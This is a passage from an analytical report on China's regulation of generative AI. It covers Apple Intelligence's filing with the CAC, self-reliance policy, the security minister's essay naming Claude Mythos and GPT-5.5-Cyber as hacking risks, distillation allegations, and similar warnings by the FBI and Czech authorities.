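Apple's case shows what a foreign company has to do to offer AI services in China. In most markets, Apple Intelligence combines Apple's own models with ChatGPT, which Apple cannot offer in China. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that seven AI services for smartphones had completed filing under the Measures. The notice, reproduced in IT之家's *苹果 Apple 智能在列，网信部门发布 7 款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026), lists services from Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that these were the first models the CAC had cleared specifically for phones.

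The July filing covered only the iPhone. 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) identifies the filer as Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), a local subsidiary. On 9 November the Shanghai internet regulator announced that Apple had also completed filing for iPads and Mac laptops. Apple had opened some of the features to testers on 4 November and planned to release them to Chinese users in December.

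It is less clear whose models the service uses. The Standard's *Apple Intelligence AI service registered with Chinas cyberspace regulator* (2026) reports that Alibaba confirmed Apple would build in its Qwen model, and that an unnamed source said Baidu's technology would be included too. Qwen is supposed to handle text, images and content generation through Siri and Apple's writing tools. In August, three people told Reuters that Apple had also trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support. According to the Reuters story, carried in AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026), this would make Apple the first foreign company approved to offer a proprietary model in China. Neither Apple nor Alibaba commented, and the sources did not explain which tasks Apple's model would handle and which the Chinese models would.

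So being foreign does not disqualify a company, but Apple needed a local subsidiary, a Chinese partner and a special version of its product. Alibaba's chairman confirmed the partnership in February 2025, about seventeen months before the first filing. OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their services in China, have much less reason to take these steps.

### After filing

Filing tests a service before launch, and a good result can be a poor guide to how the company runs it later, so the police network bureau gave a reminder in December 2026 that filing is only an entry procedure. The bureau's account in 每日经济新闻 describes companies that buy security equipment and leave it switched off, or write rules that nobody follows. It warned that if a company can't show it has applied a policy, that policy may count against the company in an inspection. It wants companies to detect the intent behind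 risky requests, check how people will use sensitive answers, and keep records that can be used to trace data back to its source.

Much of the filing test consists of checking a chatbot's answers, which helps explain why operators focus on reducing wrong outputs. Even if a chatbot passes every political question, its operator could still be storing users' conversations on an unprotected server.

### The users whom the rules barely reach

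Article 4 of the Measures applies to both users and providers of generative AI, but the penalties in Article 21 are for providers, and the filing system doesn't involve users. If an engineer in Shenzhen opens Claude through a VPN, she has no service to file, and Anthropic isn't offering her one. The police can warn or fine her for using the VPN under much older rules on international internet connections, but those rules cover how she connected, not what she asked Claude.

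The Measures may also not cover her employer if it uses AI only internally. The ministry aims its notices at people like her and relies mostly on persuasion. Secrecy law gives the authorities much more power over her if she types in a classified design. If she asks Claude about the Cultural Revolution and believes the answer, the ministry can warn her that the answer may be biased, but the Measures give it no power to correct the model.

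## How do the warnings relate to China's drive for self-reliance in AI?

China's self-reliance policy aims to build AI on Chinese chips, software and models so that foreign suppliers cannot cut the country off. It also aims to give users good Chinese alternatives to foreign models such as Claude, whose answers Chinese officials can't correct. The policy is older than the ministry's AI warnings, and most of it is unrelated to espionage. The clearest link between the policy and the warnings is in Minister Chen's writing.

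### What the policy texts ask for

Xi Jinping set out the current policy on 25 April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he told officials to "uphold self-reliance and self-strengthening", mobilise resources nationwide and give priority to practical applications. According to the Chinese account of the session, he also singled out high-end chips and basic software as problems to solve. American export controls have hurt China most in chips.

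In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which is mostly about getting people to use AI. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists the plan's six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It also supports work on AI chips and the software that runs on them. *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report by a state research institute (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026), describes a flywheel in which innovation and application drive each other, and argues that safety has to be part of it.

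The State Council was urging people to adopt AI, so the ministry could hardly tell them to avoid it. Its notices are mostly about using AI carefully, and faster adoption will mean more careless users who need those warnings.

The Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI since 1 January 2026. Its first paragraph, quoted in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou Xuegeng, 2026), commits the state to supporting basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The article doesn't require anyone to buy Chinese products. Zou, a law professor in Beijing, thinks the legislature avoided treating AI either as a danger to wall off or as an industry to exempt from regulation. The amended law also allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for network operators whose neglect of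 their security duties has especially serious consequences, and up to 1 million yuan for the people directly responsible.

The 2023 Measures come a little closer to that. Article 6 encourages independent innovation in generative AI algorithms, frameworks (the software that developers use to build models), chips and supporting platforms. It also encourages the use of "secure and trustworthy" chips, software, tools and computing power. Chinese officials often use such phrases to favour domestic suppliers, because a product is less secure if a foreign government can cut off its supply. But the article doesn't require any of this, and it also calls for international cooperation on equal terms. Developers have still been able to file models trained on American Nvidia chips.

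### Chen's version

Chen had linked technology to security before his long essay on AI. In 2024, ten years after Xi introduced his broad concept of national security, Chen called for greater technological self-reliance and better ways to counter foreign sanctions in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*.

Chen applied the idea to AI in his essay of 13 September 2026, which Caixin's introduction linked to the national security reforms in China's new five-year plan. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and explains Xi's thinking on it under eight headings. In the section on development policy, he repeats Xi's words from April 2025 about mobilisation, self-reliance and applications, and adds that innovation should be the main driving force, with "security as the baseline requirement". He wants China to treat AI as a strategic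 industry, and he presents security as a condition for developing it quickly.

One of Chen's six risks is that other countries will hold China back. According to *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), an account of his essay by the financial portal 金融界, Chen accuses "relevant countries" of exploiting their lead in AI theory, model design and computing power. He says they use "safeguarding national security" as a pretext for entity lists (blacklists of companies that suppliers need a licence to sell to), technology controls, monopolies over industry standards, and closed ecosystems. In his view, this stops other countries from importing advanced equipment and splits the global supply chain.

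He doesn't name the United States, but it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so this part of the complaint has a clear factual basis. The part about closed ecosystems is weaker, because OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial reasons to keep their leading models proprietary, and they do so for American customers too.

Closed models are also a convenient target for China. Martin notes that Chinese labs have become major supporters of open-weight models, and analysts see this support partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence standards abroad. Chen calls AI an "international public good" and wants it to help the Global South close an "intelligence gap".

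Xi had made a similar complaint two months earlier, at the World AI Conference on 17 July. He urged countries to oppose both stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting their own security above that of others, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). OpenAI could say much the same about China, where the rules that keep ChatGPT off the market list national security among their purposes. American chip controls go further in one respect, because they restrict what companies in other countries can buy, while China's rules mostly restrict what people can use at home.

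### Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Chen names only two foreign models in his list of risks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, both in a passage about hacking. He treats them as signs that AI is making it much faster to find software flaws and write malware. 金融界 quotes him as saying that some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk, link them into a route through a network and automatically complete complex attacks. He sees this as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure.

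China's spy chief gives no example of an attack, as Stan (2026) points out in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, and he doesn't allege that anyone has used either model against China.

His technical point is sound, and Western governments agree with it. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that leading AI models could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin reported in September that vulnerability reports had since reached record levels, but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks.

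Chen leaves out how people in China use the same tools. Days before his essay, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search autonomously for vulnerabilities. Two of its operators were apparently undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group found several zero-day flaws (unknown to the software's maker) in a major security product. Martin also cites leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure.

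Still, the hacking threat gives Chen a better argument for self-reliance than the leak cases do. Suppose a model like Mythos can find flaws in the software that runs a Chinese power grid. The grid's engineers would want to find those flaws before attackers do, but Anthropic's terms don't let them use Claude. They would need a Chinese model that is about as good. This argument works even if no intelligence service has ever read a Chinese user's prompts.

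### What he wants the government to do

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises Chen's proposals:

- closer coordination between government departments, and stronger security reviews
- a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings
- more research into where AI is heading, and into the principles and key technologies behind it, including computing chips and software
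- faster work on laws that specifically cover AI research, development, use and oversight

He also wants China to oppose "hegemonism and technological barriers" and promote the open sharing of results.

Only the item on chips and software contains a concrete proposal for self-reliance. The summary doesn't include a ban on foreign models, a rule that state bodies must buy Chinese ones, or a new role for the ministry in licensing AI. The CAC still writes most of the detailed guidance, and it released a new version of its AI governance framework the day after Chen's essay. According to Martin, the framework focuses on autonomous agents and AI in physical machines, treats loss of control as a core risk, and has no legal force.

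### Chinese developers and American models

Self-reliance has not ended the demand for American models, as the trade in relay services shows. Some Chinese companies may also be using those models to build their own through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Many AI companies do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

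In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, US agencies alleged that six Chinese companies had copied capabilities from American models by querying them on a large scale. Chinese officials had dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as baseless.

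The accusers are a commercial rival and a rival government, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. A supplier can count suspicious queries, but measuring how much the answers improved someone else's model is much harder. If the allegations are broadly right, though, some of China's progress towards independence relies on access to the American models it is trying to replace.

Distillation also complicates the ministry's account, in its notices, of valuable information leaving China. In distillation, the valuable material comes into China in the answers, and the questions sent abroad may be of little value. If the ministry wanted Chinese AI to catch up quickly, it might not be in a hurry to stop distillation.

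### Leaks, products or politics?

The simplest explanation for the warnings is that the ministry is worried about leaks. People put sensitive material into chatbots, and many organisations in China have left their own AI systems open to the internet. Much of the advice is what any competent security office would give, and it also covers open-source tools and Chinese online services. Court records tracing a leak from a chatbot to a foreign agency would make this explanation much stronger. Their absence doesn't count heavily against it, because counter-espionage agencies have good reasons to keep such details secret.

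Another possibility is that the ministry wants to steer users and buyers towards Chinese products. Its advice on relays tends to have that effect, but this doesn't prove that the ministry intends it. The ministry would also be an odd choice for this role, because the government has more direct ways to influence buyers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 on a 2022 directive for state companies to replace foreign software by 2027. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't sell to Chinese customers, so the ministry has few lawful sales to divert from them.

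A purchasing rule or company ban that cited one of the ministry's notices would be good evidence for this explanation. It would also be good evidence if the ministry publicised leaks through foreign products but not similar leaks through Chinese ones, though this is hard to check because the ministry's cases are anonymous.

Another possible explanation is that the warnings mainly serve political control. Chen puts political security first among his six risks, and Purbrick found that the ministry's posts in general encourage suspicion of foreigners. Apple's approval fits this explanation better than it fits protectionism, because it suggests that a foreign company can enter the market if it accepts Chinese supervision. But the ministry has said little about what American models tell people about Chinese politics, though an agency preoccupied with ideas might be expected to start there. Its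 advice about passwords and access keys also has no obvious political use. Evidence that officers were punishing people for asking a foreign chatbot about Tiananmen, when no secrets were involved, would point strongly to political control.

These motives can coexist, and their importance probably varies with the audience. Concern about leaks explains most of the practical advice on WeChat. Chen's essay, written for officials, is much more about competition between states and about party rule. Commercial protection explains the least, although Chinese AI companies benefit from the warnings.

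### Similar warnings about China

Other governments warn their citizens about Chinese technology in similar terms. In March 2026 the FBI warned Americans about foreign-developed mobile apps, particularly Chinese ones. It argued mainly that companies that keep data or systems in China must obey national security laws that could give the Chinese government access to users' information. It also noted that an app with permission to read a phone's contacts can collect details about people who have never installed it. The FBI's advice was very close to the MSS's. It told users to turn off unnecessary data sharing, download apps from official stores and keep their devices updated.

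The Czech Republic's cyber agency, NÚKIB, went further on 3 September 2025, warning about products and services that send data to China or let someone there manage equipment remotely. It rated the threat "high". The warning covers technology including cameras, cars, solar inverters and AI models.

NÚKIB also cited Chinese laws on state access to data, and could point to a specific incident in which the Czech government had publicly blamed APT31, a hacking group associated with the MSS, for a campaign against its foreign ministry. That is evidence of Chinese espionage, but it doesn't show that the hackers got in through a camera or chatbot.

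The Czech warning has legal consequences, unlike the FBI's notice or the MSS's posts. Operators of critical infrastructure and other organisations covered by the country's Cybersecurity Act must include the threat in their risk assessments and respond to it. They may keep using Chinese products if they can manage the risk. For ordinary users, the warning is only advice. An earlier NÚKIB warning about DeepSeek led the Czech government to ban the company's products from state administration in July 2025.

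The FBI and NÚKIB both rely heavily on what Chinese law allows. Chen could have made a similar argument about American AI companies by citing Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies compel communications companies to help them collect the messages of foreigners abroad. It is debatable how far Section 702 covers chatbot prompts, but the law is public, and Chen doesn't mention it in his passage on data leaks.
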